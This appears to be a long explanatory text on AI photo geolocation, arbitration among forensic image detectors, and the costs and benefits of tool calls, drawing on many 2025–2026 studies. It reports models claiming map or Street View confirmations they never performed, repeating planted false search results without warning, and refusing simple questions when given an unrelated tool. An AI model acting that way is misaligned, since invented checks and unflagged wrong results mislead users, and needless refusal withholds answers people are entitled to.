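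A language model scored each list by rating, out of 100, how similar each statement in it was to the expert's whole list. The average rating is the precision, *P*. Rating each of the expert's statements against the tested model's whole list and averaging the results gives the recall, *R*, which measures how well the tested model covered the expert's clues. The combined score, *F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), is high only if both are high.

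| Who gave the reasons | Right country | Average *F*1 |
|---|---|---|
| The three experts, scored against each other | 90% to 97% | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| A language model that knew the place but never saw the picture | not applicable | 18.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the country about as often as the weakest expert, but its reasons overlapped much less with the experts' reasons. Llama's reasons scored only a little better than reasons invented without seeing the picture.

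A low *F*1 doesn't prove that a model's reasons are false. Even the experts scored only 56.7 when compared with each other, because different true clues can lead to the same country. The language model that scored the reasons also wasn't shown the pictures. Individual answers are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine, but apparently by citing nonexistent Cyrillic letters on a bus stop, which it read as part of a nearby city's name. It also said Google Maps had confirmed the location, though it had no access to Google Maps.

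James Hays, one of the researchers, thinks the models recognise a place as a whole and then come up with supporting evidence, some of it true and some made up. Software may also lose small details when it shrinks the image. The experts used distant snow poles and the dashes of a road's edge line, both of which the models missed. A model's list of clues is therefore useful mainly because the user can check it, for example by looking for a sign the model cites.

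### Map checks that never happened

Talreja and colleagues found invented searches like the Google Maps one in models from several makers, though none of the models had any tools. Di Gisi and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing a photo of Copenhagen's Nørrebro district with maps and Street View to confirm the viewpoint. They treat this as real cross-checking, but the comparison probably existed only in the model's text. Their prompt gave the model no tools either, and the "actions" they requested were only written inferences.

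After the 澎湃新闻 test, ChatGPT wrote that it hadn't actually matched the terrain in Google Earth. A user's prompt for OpenAI's o3, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, includes a warning against this: "You tend to imagine you checked satellite imagery and got confirmation". If a model writes "Street View confirms this" but no map tool returned a result, that statement is still part of the guess.

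### Giving the model a real map

Several agents built in 2026 have maps or search tools. The one in *Thinking with Map* (2026) proposes a place, looks up nearby shops and landmarks, and opens map and satellite views to compare the surroundings, repeating this until it settles on an answer. *REVERSE* (2026) lets an agent crop the picture and run a reverse image search on that part alone, but the agent must then judge the results. Before each tool call in *SpotAgent* (2026), the model must state what it has seen, what is missing and why it needs the tool. One of those tools turns a place name into coordinates. A wrong name gives exact coordinates for the wrong place, so this tool can make a guess look precise without testing it.

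Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool in the 澎湃新闻 test, comes closest to an investigator's method. It finds candidate locations using metadata, readable text and a reverse image search. It tests them by comparing the sun's direction, shadows, terrain and skyline with map data, and by matching the photo to satellite and street-level images. A language model examines only the best few candidates. The report gives coordinates, an error radius and the supporting images.

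Some evidence suggests that tools improve accuracy. Di Gisi and colleagues cite an earlier study of Street View images in which agents with tools reduced the median error by a further 30%. Postma and Ramalho call preliminary tests of Bellingcat's own tools promising. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* reports that a small open model trained to use tools named the right city 72.7% of the time on its developers' own test, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the training. Geo-Sleuth and ChatGPT each placed six of the ten 澎湃新闻 photos within a kilometre, but ten photos are too few to show which is better.

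Search can also make a wrong guess more convincing. Given a photo of a Chilean waterfront, ChatGPT supported its guess of Bahía Porvenir with a 2023 government decree it had found, which mentioned a jetty, a promenade and boathouses there. The decree shows that the bay has a jetty, but many other bays have one too. The fact-checkers warn that once a model has picked the wrong place, it can easily keep collecting material that supports that choice.

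A better check is one that a wrong guess would probably fail. The o3 prompt describes a case where the model compared its guess of Buffalo, New York, with London and kept Buffalo, although the photo came from somewhere else in the region. London was too easy to reject, so the model should have compared Buffalo with the towns around it.

### When a guess is the best lead

When a reverse image search can't find an earlier copy of a bystander's photo and the file has no coordinates, the model's guess may be the best lead available, and withholding it because it is unconfirmed would help nobody. A circle with a radius of 37 km covers about 4,300 square kilometres, which is a lot to search but very little compared with the 149 million square kilometres of land on Earth. Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, comparing the new models to an electric whisk. They speed up the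 job, but someone still has to check the result.

A rough guess can be enough to cast serious doubt on a caption. Porto and northern Italy are about 1,500 km apart, so a model that is usually within 100 km can tell them apart without knowing the town. But if the model guesses Porto after reading a caption that mentions Porto, the match doesn't confirm the caption, because the model may only be repeating it. Asking about the photo again in a new conversation, without the caption, would make the guess more informative. Before anyone publishes the name of the street, or acts on it in a war or a rescue, the model or a person has to find that street on a map.

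A model should make clear which parts of its answer are uncertain. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) quotes ChatGPT saying that a red-brick building suggested Northern England, perhaps a cemetery in Manchester, but that it couldn't be certain of the exact site. The photo came from Birmingham, which isn't in Northern England, so ChatGPT should have expressed more doubt about the region too.

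Models get the country right much more often than the exact place, so they can reasonably be more confident about the country. For the flood photo, a good answer might give the evidence for its guess, an alternative, and a way to check: "This is probably northern Italy, going by the number plate and the shop sign, though it could be Italian-speaking Switzerland. I haven't compared the street with a map, so I can't name the town. The bridge behind the church would be the easiest thing to look for on satellite images."

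### Photos that a model shouldn't locate

A stranger's selfie on a balcony may also have no earlier copy online but contain plenty of clues to the place. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photos. On photos like those people post on social media, GPT-4.1 was within 1 km in 61% of cases. On street views from around the world, it was within 100 km in only 11.6%. About 85% of the social media photos contained readable text, which probably explains much of the difference. But people do post photos with signs and shop names, so the models were most precise with the kind of picture most likely to expose someone.

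Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report from the same research project, lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and the publication of people's private details among the risks, and notes that removing a photo's GPS data doesn't prevent them. PetaPixel says someone might be able to find a person's live location from an Instagram Story. Anthropic argues that many people have been safe mainly because analysts' time is expensive, and that cheap models remove that protection. The company has added classifiers to block surveillance misuse.

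Better tools would increase the risk to privacy. A guess that is 37 km out is little use to a stalker, but a confirmed match on Street View can lead them to someone's home. If someone asks where a private person lives or is right now, the model should refuse and should not run the map search.

Investigators can fairly reply that they need this skill to show where an airstrike landed or that a viral video comes from another country, and that a ban on locating photos would stop that work too. The model that refuses also isn't always the one that locates photos most precisely. In Grainge and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a usable answer 61.4% of the time, largely because it refused, while the more precise GPT-4.1 always answered the same neutral request. And if one company's models refuse, people can still use others. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people can run themselves,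 placed 16.7% of Anthropic's photos within 1 km. Refusal still makes it harder for a casual stalker to locate a photo, since they may not go to the trouble of running such a model.

It is better for a model to decide whether to refuse based on the photo's subject than to refuse to locate photos in general. A flooded street or a bombed building is a matter of public interest, so the model should check the location on a map. With a private person's photo, the model can often answer the factual question without giving an address. For example, if a stranger's holiday picture is captioned as taken in Spain, the model can tell the user whether the road signs look Spanish without identifying the hotel.

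## What should a model do when forensic detectors disagree?

Many pictures have no earlier copy online, no signed record and no watermark. A forensic detector can still check them for traces that a generator or an editing program leaves by accident. But each detector covers only some of these traces, so detectors often give conflicting results for the same picture. A model that uses them must then decide which result to believe.

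### What detectors look for

Some detectors examine noise, the fine grain that remains after a filter removes the visible scene. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several such filters. One subtracts the average brightness of the 3-by-3 block around each pixel from that pixel's brightness. If a pixel in a clear sky has a brightness of 120 and its block averages 117, the filter leaves 3. In a photo, much of this noise comes from the camera's sensor. Many generators enlarge a picture from a smaller grid as they build it, which creates unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

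Other detectors analyze an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and a generator may make some of these waves stronger or weaker than a camera would. Detectors can also look for traces of JPEG compression, which rounds off fine detail in small blocks. A piece pasted in from another photo may have a different compression history from its surroundings.

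The newest detectors mostly rely on learned features. A neural network pretrained on huge numbers of pictures turns the image into an embedding, and a simple classifier separates real from generated. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) found that the classifier can work without any fake images to train on. The method uses a network that places texts and images in the same space, and subtracts the embedding of the text "a real image" from that of "an AI-generated image". A picture's score is the dot product of its embedding with this difference. With one recent network, the score ranked a fake above a real picture 95.7% of the time, averaged over 24 test sets. With CLIP, an older network, the figure was only 55.7%, perhaps because CLIP had seen fewer AI-generated images in training.

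None of these traces appears in every fake. A generator with a new design may leave different noise, and a detector for swapped faces will return a score for a landscape even when it contains no faces.

### New generators and re-saved files

Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors, as their developers had released them, on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most did little better than guessing. AIDE correctly labeled 99.3% of the real photos but detected only 0.1% of the fakes. After training on about 12,700 images from the team's new collection, it detected 88.2% of the fakes, but its accuracy on real photos fell to 86.1%. The training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so the developers would probably have to retrain AIDE for newer generators.

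Better-designed detectors lose less accuracy on new generators. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2025 detector called B-Free has an average balanced accuracy of 90.0% on standard test sets and 63.6% on the latest generators. Their own detector, an extended version of the two-sentence method, falls from 98.3% to 87.5%. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Cai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.5% for a similar design on nine sets of images resembling those that circulate online, where AIDE gets 57.0%. A developer who chooses carefully can therefore get a much better detector than the typical published one.

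Sharing a picture can also weaken the evidence. *DailyBench* (2026) points out that JPEG compression suppresses the fine, high-frequency traces that many detectors use. In the tests in *Déjà VAE* (2026), resizing a picture and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points.

Some detectors have partly learned to recognise file formats instead of fakes, because the real pictures in training sets are mostly JPEGs and the generated ones are mostly PNGs. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which every real image had one set of JPEG settings and every generated image had another, so software could have separated the two groups without reading any pixels. A detector's published score may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on a user's screenshot.

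### Why a vote doesn't settle it

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFoX*, ran four detectors on images from seven public collections, and the detectors disagreed on 43.1% of the images. A majority vote among the four detectors and GPT-4o was right on 76% of the original images in one collection, but on only 51% of images that had passed through social media.

Taking a vote among detectors works best when their errors are independent, but compression can weaken several detectors at once. Voting also assumes that the detectors all test for the same thing. If someone has swapped a face in an otherwise authentic photo, a detector for wholly generated images should return a negative result, which is no reason to doubt a positive result from a face-swap detector.

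Flagging a picture whenever any detector raises an alarm avoids that problem but creates a worse one. If each of *n* detectors gives a false alarm on a share *f* of authentic images, and their mistakes are independent, the share of authentic images with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

Seven detectors that are each wrong on only 10% of authentic images would together flag 52% of them.

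### Seven detectors, an auditor for each, and a judge

Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, let AI models decide which detectors to believe. Unlike agents trained to choose detectors, their system needs no training of its own. It uses seven published detectors:

| Detector | What it is built to find | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ClipSID, D³ | Wholly generated images | Score |
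| Effort, ForensicsAdapter | Manipulated faces | Score |
| RADAR | Areas filled in by a diffusion model, the type behind many current generators | Score and map |
| NFA-ViT | Areas filled in by a diffusion model or by an older type of generator, a GAN | Score and map |
| TruFor | Filled-in areas, and parts pasted from another photo or copied within the same one | Score and map |

The system works in three stages:

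1. Software runs all seven detectors on the picture. Each score is between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as an alarm. The maps show which parts of the picture look altered.
2. An auditor, which is a vision-language model, examines one detector's result and keeps or discards it. It discards the result if the picture doesn't contain what the detector is built for, if the score is too close to 0.5, or if the map makes no sense. Each detector has its own auditor.
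3. A judge, also a vision-language model, receives the picture and the results that the auditors kept. It looks for results that can't all be true, decides whether someone has manipulated the picture, and names the detector that decided the matter.

The auditors and the judge receive information about each detector only through its tool card, a short description that people write in advance. TruFor's card lists the kinds of manipulation the detector covers, its threshold of 0.5, and instructions for reading its map. The card also includes a warning that a low score doesn't rule out manipulation if the map shows a concentrated hot spot in a plausible place.

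In one example, four of the seven detectors flagged an authentic photo of zebras: RADAR (score 1.00), Effort (0.70), ForensicsAdapter (0.59) and TruFor (0.53). Both a majority vote and the average score of 0.52 would have labeled the photo fake. The auditors discarded Effort and ForensicsAdapter because the photo shows no human faces. The judge, GPT-5, then rejected the other two results because RADAR and TruFor had highlighted different zebras, RADAR's hot spots followed the high-contrast stripes, and neither detector for wholly generated images had flagged the photo.

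### Results on unfamiliar images

Li and colleagues tested six versions of the system on 200 images from collections not used to train or evaluate the detectors. Half were authentic, and the other half contained 20 examples of each of five kinds of manipulation. The simplest version, score fusion, used no AI model to weigh the results. It averaged the scores for each kind of manipulation and flagged an image if any detector scored above 0.5. The others used GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

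| Version | Fakes flagged | Authentic images cleared | Fakes credited to a suitable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score fusion | 100% | 7% | 61% |
| GPT-4o as auditors and judge | 99% | 28% | 63% |
| Gemma doing both jobs in one step | 96% | 37% | 70% |
| Gemma auditors, Gemma judge without guidance | 98% | 39% | 77% |
| Gemma auditors and judge | 95% | 47% | 74% |
| Gemma auditors, GPT-5 judge | 86% | 82% | 72% |

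Separate auditors helped, as did telling the judge about conflicts and false alarms, but changing the judge from Gemma to GPT-5 made the largest difference. It raised the share of authentic images cleared from 47% to 82%. Part of that gain came from GPT-5 being less inclined to call images fake. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for portraits, Gemma has a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.6 and a criterion of −0.86, while GPT-5 has a sensitivity of 2.0 and a criterion of −0.08. With a neutral criterion, Gemma's balanced accuracy would be about 78% instead of 71%, so roughly half of GPT-5's 13-point lead in balanced accuracy comes from being better at telling fake images from authentic ones.

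Fusion caught 100% of the fakes, but it also flagged 93% of the authentic images. A rule that flagged everything would have caught every fake too, so the high recall is not enough to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that finding manipulations is no longer the main difficulty. Unfamiliar images are not the main reason for the false alarms, because fusion cleared only 9.5% of the authentic images even when they came from the detectors' own test collections. Every picture goes to all seven detectors, and most of them were built for something else.

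The test has only 100 authentic images, so the true figure behind GPT-5's 82% could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 88%. Each fake contains only one kind of manipulation, and the judge is told that at most one kind can be present. If someone swapped a face and filled in part of the background, a judge that followed this rule would have to reject a correct alarm.

Using a threshold of 0.5 for every detector also makes fusion easier to beat. A higher threshold, or a rule that two detectors with the same purpose must agree, would probably have cleared more authentic images without any AI judge. But a higher threshold couldn't have removed RADAR's alarms on the zebras and on an authentic photo of a cow at sunset, since both scores were 1.00.

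### Right verdict, wrong detector

The last column of the table shows what Li and colleagues call tool-arbitration accuracy. For each fake, they check whether the detector the system named as decisive was built for that kind of manipulation. A missed fake counts as a failure.

With the GPT-5 judge, the system flagged 86 of the 100 fakes but credited a suitable detector for only 72, so it gave the right verdict for the wrong reason on the other 14. Fusion gave the right verdict for the wrong reason on 39 of 100 fakes. A detector used outside its scope flags so many images that some of them will happen to be fake.

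One fake in the test was a portrait with a swapped face. RADAR and ForensicsAdapter both gave it scores that round to 1.00, and RADAR's was slightly higher. Trusting the highest score would have meant crediting RADAR and reporting that a diffusion model had filled in part of the picture. The auditors discarded RADAR's result because its map covered almost the whole head and hair instead of a particular edit. The judge then credited ForensicsAdapter and Effort, the two face detectors.

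The difference matters to anyone checking the answer, because a fact-checker told to look for a filled-in background may find nothing wrong with it and dismiss a correct verdict. Tool-arbitration accuracy is also fairly lenient, since it requires only that the detector was the right type. TruFor would get credit for a pasted-in object even if its map highlighted the wrong part of the picture.

### The cost of false alarms

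Half of the test images were fake, but the share is much lower in many real settings. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 images, of which 100 are manipulated. At the rates that Li and colleagues measured, the results would be:

| Version | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score fusion | 100 | 837 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemma auditors and judge | 95 | 477 | 17% | 5 |
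| Gemma auditors, GPT-5 judge | 86 | 162 | 35% | 14 |

Fusion is almost useless here because its alarm raises the chance that an image is fake only from 10% before any check to 11%. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fake by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 1.00 / 0.93, or about 1.1, for fusion and 0.86 / 0.18, or about 4.8, for the GPT-5 judge.

Even with the best judge, nearly two in three alarms would be false. A model shouldn't tell a user that a photo is fake based on an alarm alone, but the newsroom could still examine the 248 flagged images first.

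### When judging by eye does better

A model that always defers to its tools can do worse than one that judges the image by eye. On images that had passed through social media, GPT-4o on its own was right 79% of the time, according to Yu and colleagues, compared with 51% for a majority vote of the four detectors and 66% for the best single detector. Their full system, in which a language model weighs the detectors' results against GPT-4o's description of the image, also did worse than GPT-4o alone, at 73%.

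But on a different collection, GPT-4o was right on just 53% of the images, while the detector PatchShuffle was right on 96%. PatchShuffle's accuracy fell from 86% on original images to 50% on the social media copies. So the model needs to consider what has happened to the file. If the user has uploaded a screenshot from a social network, a noise detector finding nothing is very weak evidence that the image is authentic.

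Yu and colleagues also built a test from images on which the detectors conflicted especially often. The majority vote was right on 62% of these images, GPT-4o judging by eye on 73%, and the full system on 80%. This is the best evidence that a model can benefit from conflicting detectors if it weighs their results instead of counting votes. Li and colleagues never tested GPT-5 without the detectors, so their results can't show whether it benefited from them.

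Detectors can also distract a model from the question the user asked. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) added a detector's verdict to a system that checks image captions by searching for evidence. The system's *F*1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on one test set and from 0.55 to 0.51 on another. Most of the false items in the first set paired an image with misleading text, so the detector often labeled the image "real" when the claim was false, as even a perfect detector would with the flood photo.

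### Trusting tools too much

Models often accept a tool's result even when they could have done better alone. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and secretly replaced the correct answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. The models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time overall, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. For four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, the second figure was between 33% and 40%.

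In their reasoning, some models questioned the false result and even stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the false result without a warning. Telling models to verify results reduced the problem, as did labelling a source as unreliable. This suggests that a tool card should list a detector's known failures as well as its scope.

These tests used text, and the effect may be weaker with pictures. In *ToolGate* (2026), a wrong tool result overturned a model's correct reading of an image in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. That figure is rough because an AI model labelled which tool results were wrong, and its labels differed between two rounds in 35% of the cases.

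*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests that this trust arises because a search nearly always returns something, and agents tend to treat having searched as due diligence regardless of the quality of the results. Detectors have the same weakness, since a face detector returns a precise-looking score even for a photo of a zebra.

### Explaining away a correct alarm

A sceptical model can also dismiss correct alarms. Fusion flagged all 100 fakes in Li and colleagues' test, so at least one detector had flagged each one. The version with the GPT-5 judge still called 14 of them authentic. Some of those alarms may have come from unsuitable detectors, but the Gemma judge, working with the same kind of auditors, missed only five fakes. GPT-5's scepticism therefore led it to clear many more authentic photos but also to miss some fakes.

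GPT-5's reasoning about the zebra photo shows how this could happen. It argued that the photo was authentic because the lighting was consistent and RADAR's hot spots followed the stripes. Both points were reasonable, and the conclusion was correct. But if someone had used a good generator to add a zebra to the scene, the lighting might look just as consistent and the hot spots might still follow the stripes.

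Yu and colleagues observed this kind of error in their own system. During long chains of reasoning, the language model sometimes gave more weight to a scene's plausibility than to small flaws in the pixels, and judged highly coherent fakes to be real. This is a serious weakness because a detector is most useful for fakes that look right to a model.

Models ignore correct results from other tools too. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied small open models that solve maths problems by writing and running code. In every combination of model and test, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result. They reduced the problem by measuring how confident the model was in the code it had written. The system then told the model to accept the result if confidence was high and to think again if it wasn't. Similarly, a model could decide how well a detector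 suits the picture before seeing the score, which would make it harder to invent a reason for dismissing an unwelcome alarm.

### When the conflict remains

Sometimes neither the picture nor the tool cards can resolve the disagreement. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025) argues that forensic agents should then refuse to decide and pass the case on. For a chatbot, that means telling the user which detectors disagree and what else could help, such as the original file or an earlier copy.

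Suppose an insurer asks whether a photo of a dented car door has been edited. TruFor flags the dent, but NFA-ViT and RADAR don't. A good answer might be: "One of the three detectors I used to look for edits flagged the dent. Reflections on the paint could have caused a false alarm, so I can't tell whether someone has altered the photo. You could ask the customer for the original file and a second photo from another angle."

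## When is a tool call worth making?

Running three detectors on the photo of the car door took time and did not answer the insurer's question. Whether the model should have run them depends on how often such a check improves the answer, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much time and other resources the check takes.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision to call a tool into need, utility and affordability. Its experiments used text questions, but the definitions apply equally well to images.

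### Need, utility and affordability

Suppose a model answers a question once without the tool and once with it, and the answers get scores *s*₀ and *s*₁, each between 0 and 1. The model needs the tool if *s*₀ is below the acceptable level. The utility of the tool is *s*₁ − *s*₀, which is negative if the tool makes the answer worse. A call is affordable if its utility justifies its cost. If the budget covers only *K* calls, they are best used on the *K* questions with the largest positive utility.

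Utility can't exceed need, if we measure need by how far the unaided answer falls short of a perfect one. No score can be higher than 1, so

*s*₁ − *s*₀ ≤ 1 − *s*₀.

A model that scores 0.85 out of 1 without tools can gain at most 0.15 from any tool. This limit applies only to what the score measures. If the score counts correct facts, a tool can still improve an answer with a perfect score by adding a link to its source.

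Wu and colleagues compare whole answers, but checking a picture often takes several calls. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines the utility of a single call as the chance of solving the task with that call and all the earlier ones, minus the chance with the earlier ones alone. By this definition, a map comparison may be very useful for a photo with no earlier copy online, but nearly useless once a reverse image search has found a news page that names the street.

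### What search added

In the main test, Wu and colleagues took 500 names of people, places, products and other things from real ChatGPT conversations and asked models to write a paragraph about each. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them online. The score was the share of correct claims. They also tested the models on short factual questions and on arithmetic with a calculator.

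| Model and task | No tool | Tool every time | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, paragraphs, web search | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, paragraphs, web search | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, short questions, web search | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, squaring large numbers, calculator | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Searching every time raised GPT-5.5's score for the paragraphs by only 0.01. Searching only where it helped would have raised the score by 0.09, with searches on 39% of the names. No real system could reach that 0.09 gain, because it comes from scoring both answers and keeping the better one. Some of the gain is probably also luck, since GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs and the better of two answers would beat the average even if search made no difference.

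Without search, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote paragraphs that scored below 0.9 for 350 of the 500 names. Search moved 44% of these into a higher scoring band. It also moved 32% of the other 150, which had already scored high, into a lower band. Chance may also explain some of that drop, since answers chosen for their high scores tend to score lower on a second try.

Search did make some answers worse, though. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got a perfect score. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and wrote about the club instead, so its score fell to 0.58. A chatbot that searches for a description of a picture can go wrong in the same way, as o4-mini-high did with the damaged house in Morocco.

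*ToolGate* provides similar evidence from questions about images. It examined 15,782 calls to tools that read text in an image, find objects in it or crop it. The model had to give its best answer just before and just after each call. The call corrected a wrong answer in 11.8% of cases and spoiled a right one in 9.9%. In the rest, it made no immediate difference to whether the answer was right. Some of those calls may still have helped later, so these figures probably understate the benefit.

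Images can also distract models when they serve as evidence for a written claim. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) gave four models written claims to check, along with text evidence chosen by professional fact-checkers. Adding an image the fact-checkers had used lowered accuracy slightly in all four models, and adding one retrieved by software lowered it further. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 64.2% to 63.5% and then to 63.0%.

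### Need is easier to predict than utility

A model has to decide whether to call a tool before seeing the result, so it can only estimate need and utility. Wu and colleagues tried to predict both from hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a question. For six open models, they trained small classifiers to rank the 500 names by need and by utility. For GPT-OSS-120B, the classifier ranked a name that needed search above one that didn't 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For utility, the figure was 69%.

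The difference was clearer in some tests than in others, and for one set of questions utility was slightly easier to predict than need. But the utility classifiers didn't reliably identify the questions that would benefit most, even when the model also had a description of the tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reported better results for need, at 89% to 96% across six models.

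Wu and colleagues explain the difference by what each estimate requires. Need depends only on the model and the question, but estimating utility also requires predicting the tool's result and whether the model would use it well. A model may have some internal sign that it can't identify who took a photo, but none that shows whether a search engine has indexed that photo. An estimate of need is therefore better for ruling calls out than for justifying them. No tool can add much if the model is almost certainly right already, but if the model is probably wrong, only tests of the tool on similar pictures can show how often it would help.

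### A simple rule

A model should call a tool when the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by the cost of an error, is greater than the cost of the call:

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) × *L* > *c*.

Here *a*₀ is the chance of being right alone, *a*₁ is the chance with the tool, *L* is the cost of a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of the call, including the delay. Two invented cases show how it works:

| | Finding a news photo's source | Naming a famous landmark |
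|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 5% | 98% |
| Right with search | 60% | 97% |
| Cost of an error | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the change in accuracy | +55 | −1 |
| Cost of the call | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain | +54 | −2 |

With these costs, a call is worth making if it raises accuracy by more than one percentage point. For the landmark, even a perfect tool could add only two points, for a net gain of 1. If the model alone were right 99.5% of the time, no tool would be worth calling.

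In most cases, the harm an error could do matters more than the price of a search. Wu and colleagues report search bills of $0.94 and $5.80 for GPT-5.5 on all 500 names, or about a cent per name or less. Other limits can be tighter. TinEye, for example, allows 100 free searches a day, only for non-commercial use, according to Bellingcat. A volunteer group that receives 1,000 pictures a day should use those searches on news photos and judge landmarks by eye.

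Checks also differ in cost, so the most informative one isn't always the best choice. Suppose a map comparison would raise accuracy by 30 points and cost 40, while a reverse image search would raise it by 20 points and cost 1. If an error costs 100, the map comparison has a net benefit of −10 and the search 19. If an error costs 1,000, because a newspaper is about to name the site of an airstrike, the net benefits are 260 and 199. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when costs differ, ranking tools by usefulness alone can select the wrong ones. Its version of the rule is to add the next tool only if its expected gain per unit of cost is high enough.

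It can be hard to decide how large a penalty to put on a tool call. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system that screens eye scans for disease, offers a practical method. Its developers tried different penalties and chose the setting that used tools least while still detecting errors at a rate within one percentage point of that achieved by running every tool on every scan. A fact-checking service could set its own penalty this way, using pictures whose origin it already knows.

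### Measuring the gain

The same kind of test can supply *a*₀ and *a*₁. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared tools with GPT-5-mini alone, using sets of 300 real and 300 misleading posts. They kept a tool only if it outperformed the model alone or improved the model's performance.

| Task | GPT-5-mini alone | With the tool, or the tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text true? | 63% | 75% with Google search |
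| Is the image altered or AI-generated? | 66% | 94% for the detector DFFreq, 31% for the detector UnivFD |
| Do image and text match? | 53% | 92% with software that describes the image |

Both detectors are described as finding AI-generated images, so a model choosing by description could easily pick the one that does worse than chance. The 94% may not hold for other or newer images, because it comes from one collection, and most published detectors did little better than guessing on the newest generators in Ding and colleagues' test.

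Giving a model more tools can make it worse at part of a task. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a small toolset without any training, it identified the type of misinformation 65.2% of the time. With their own set of nine tools, it did so only 57.1% of the time, although it became better at telling real posts from fake ones.

Having a tool available can make a model's answers worse even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got 98.2% right without tools, but only 63.5% when they had a related but unnecessary tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly named an anemometer without tools, but when given a weather tool it answered that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast's accuracy did not drop. A one-sentence instruction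 about the tool's scope restored most of the lost accuracy, so a developer who adds a reverse image search should also tell the model that it may answer other questions without the tool.

### Reasons to check an answer that is probably right

A user may need evidence as well as an accurate answer. An editor deciding whether to run a photo, for example, needs more to show colleagues than a model's statement that it was 95% sure. In Wang and colleagues' EviScene test, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by only about two points. By the rule above, if an error is 100 times as bad as an extra call, that gain barely justifies one call. But the share of answers that were both right and properly supported rose by nearly 47 points. If the user needs evidence, the rule should count an answer as right only when it comes with evidence the user can check.

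Another reason to call a tool is that a question may concern events after the model's training. *TAR* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two picture questions. One shows a map and asks about a plane crash in 2025. The model could recognise Pennsylvania but had no knowledge of the crash, so it answered wrongly without a search. The other asks what a carved pole is, and the model could recognise a totem pole without help. Two models trained on this distinction used search on about a fifth fewer questions than models trained only to answer correctly, with almost no change in accuracy.

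A model may fail to detect that its knowledge is out of date. The chatbots that misidentified Pope Leo XIV as Francis easily recognised a pope, so an estimate based on how familiar the picture looked would have understated their need to search. If the caption contains a word like "yesterday", or the question is about current news, the model should search even when its estimate of its own accuracy is high.

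A search is more worthwhile when a picture is popular, because one result can serve everyone who asks about it. If 500 people upload the same viral photo, an application could search once and reuse the result. It would have to repeat the search every few hours while the story was new, since a fact check may have appeared since the last one.

### False accusations and false reassurance

The simple rule gives every error the same cost. But calling a photojournalist's authentic picture fake does a different kind of harm from telling someone that a fake is genuine. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use a standard formula for such decisions. If a false accusation costs *A* and a false reassurance costs *R*, a model should call a picture fake only when the chance that it is fake is at least

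*A* / (*A* + *R*).

The relative harm of each possible mistake also affects how useful a check is. The invented watermark test from earlier misses the 40% of AI-made images that carry no mark. If a picture has a 20% chance of being AI-made, finding no mark lowers that chance to about 10%.

| | False accusation costs 100, false reassurance 20 | False accusation costs 20, false reassurance 100 |
|---|---|---|
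| Chance needed to call it AI-made | 83% | 17% |
| Best verdict without the test | Real | AI-made |
| Best verdict if the test finds a mark | AI-made | AI-made |
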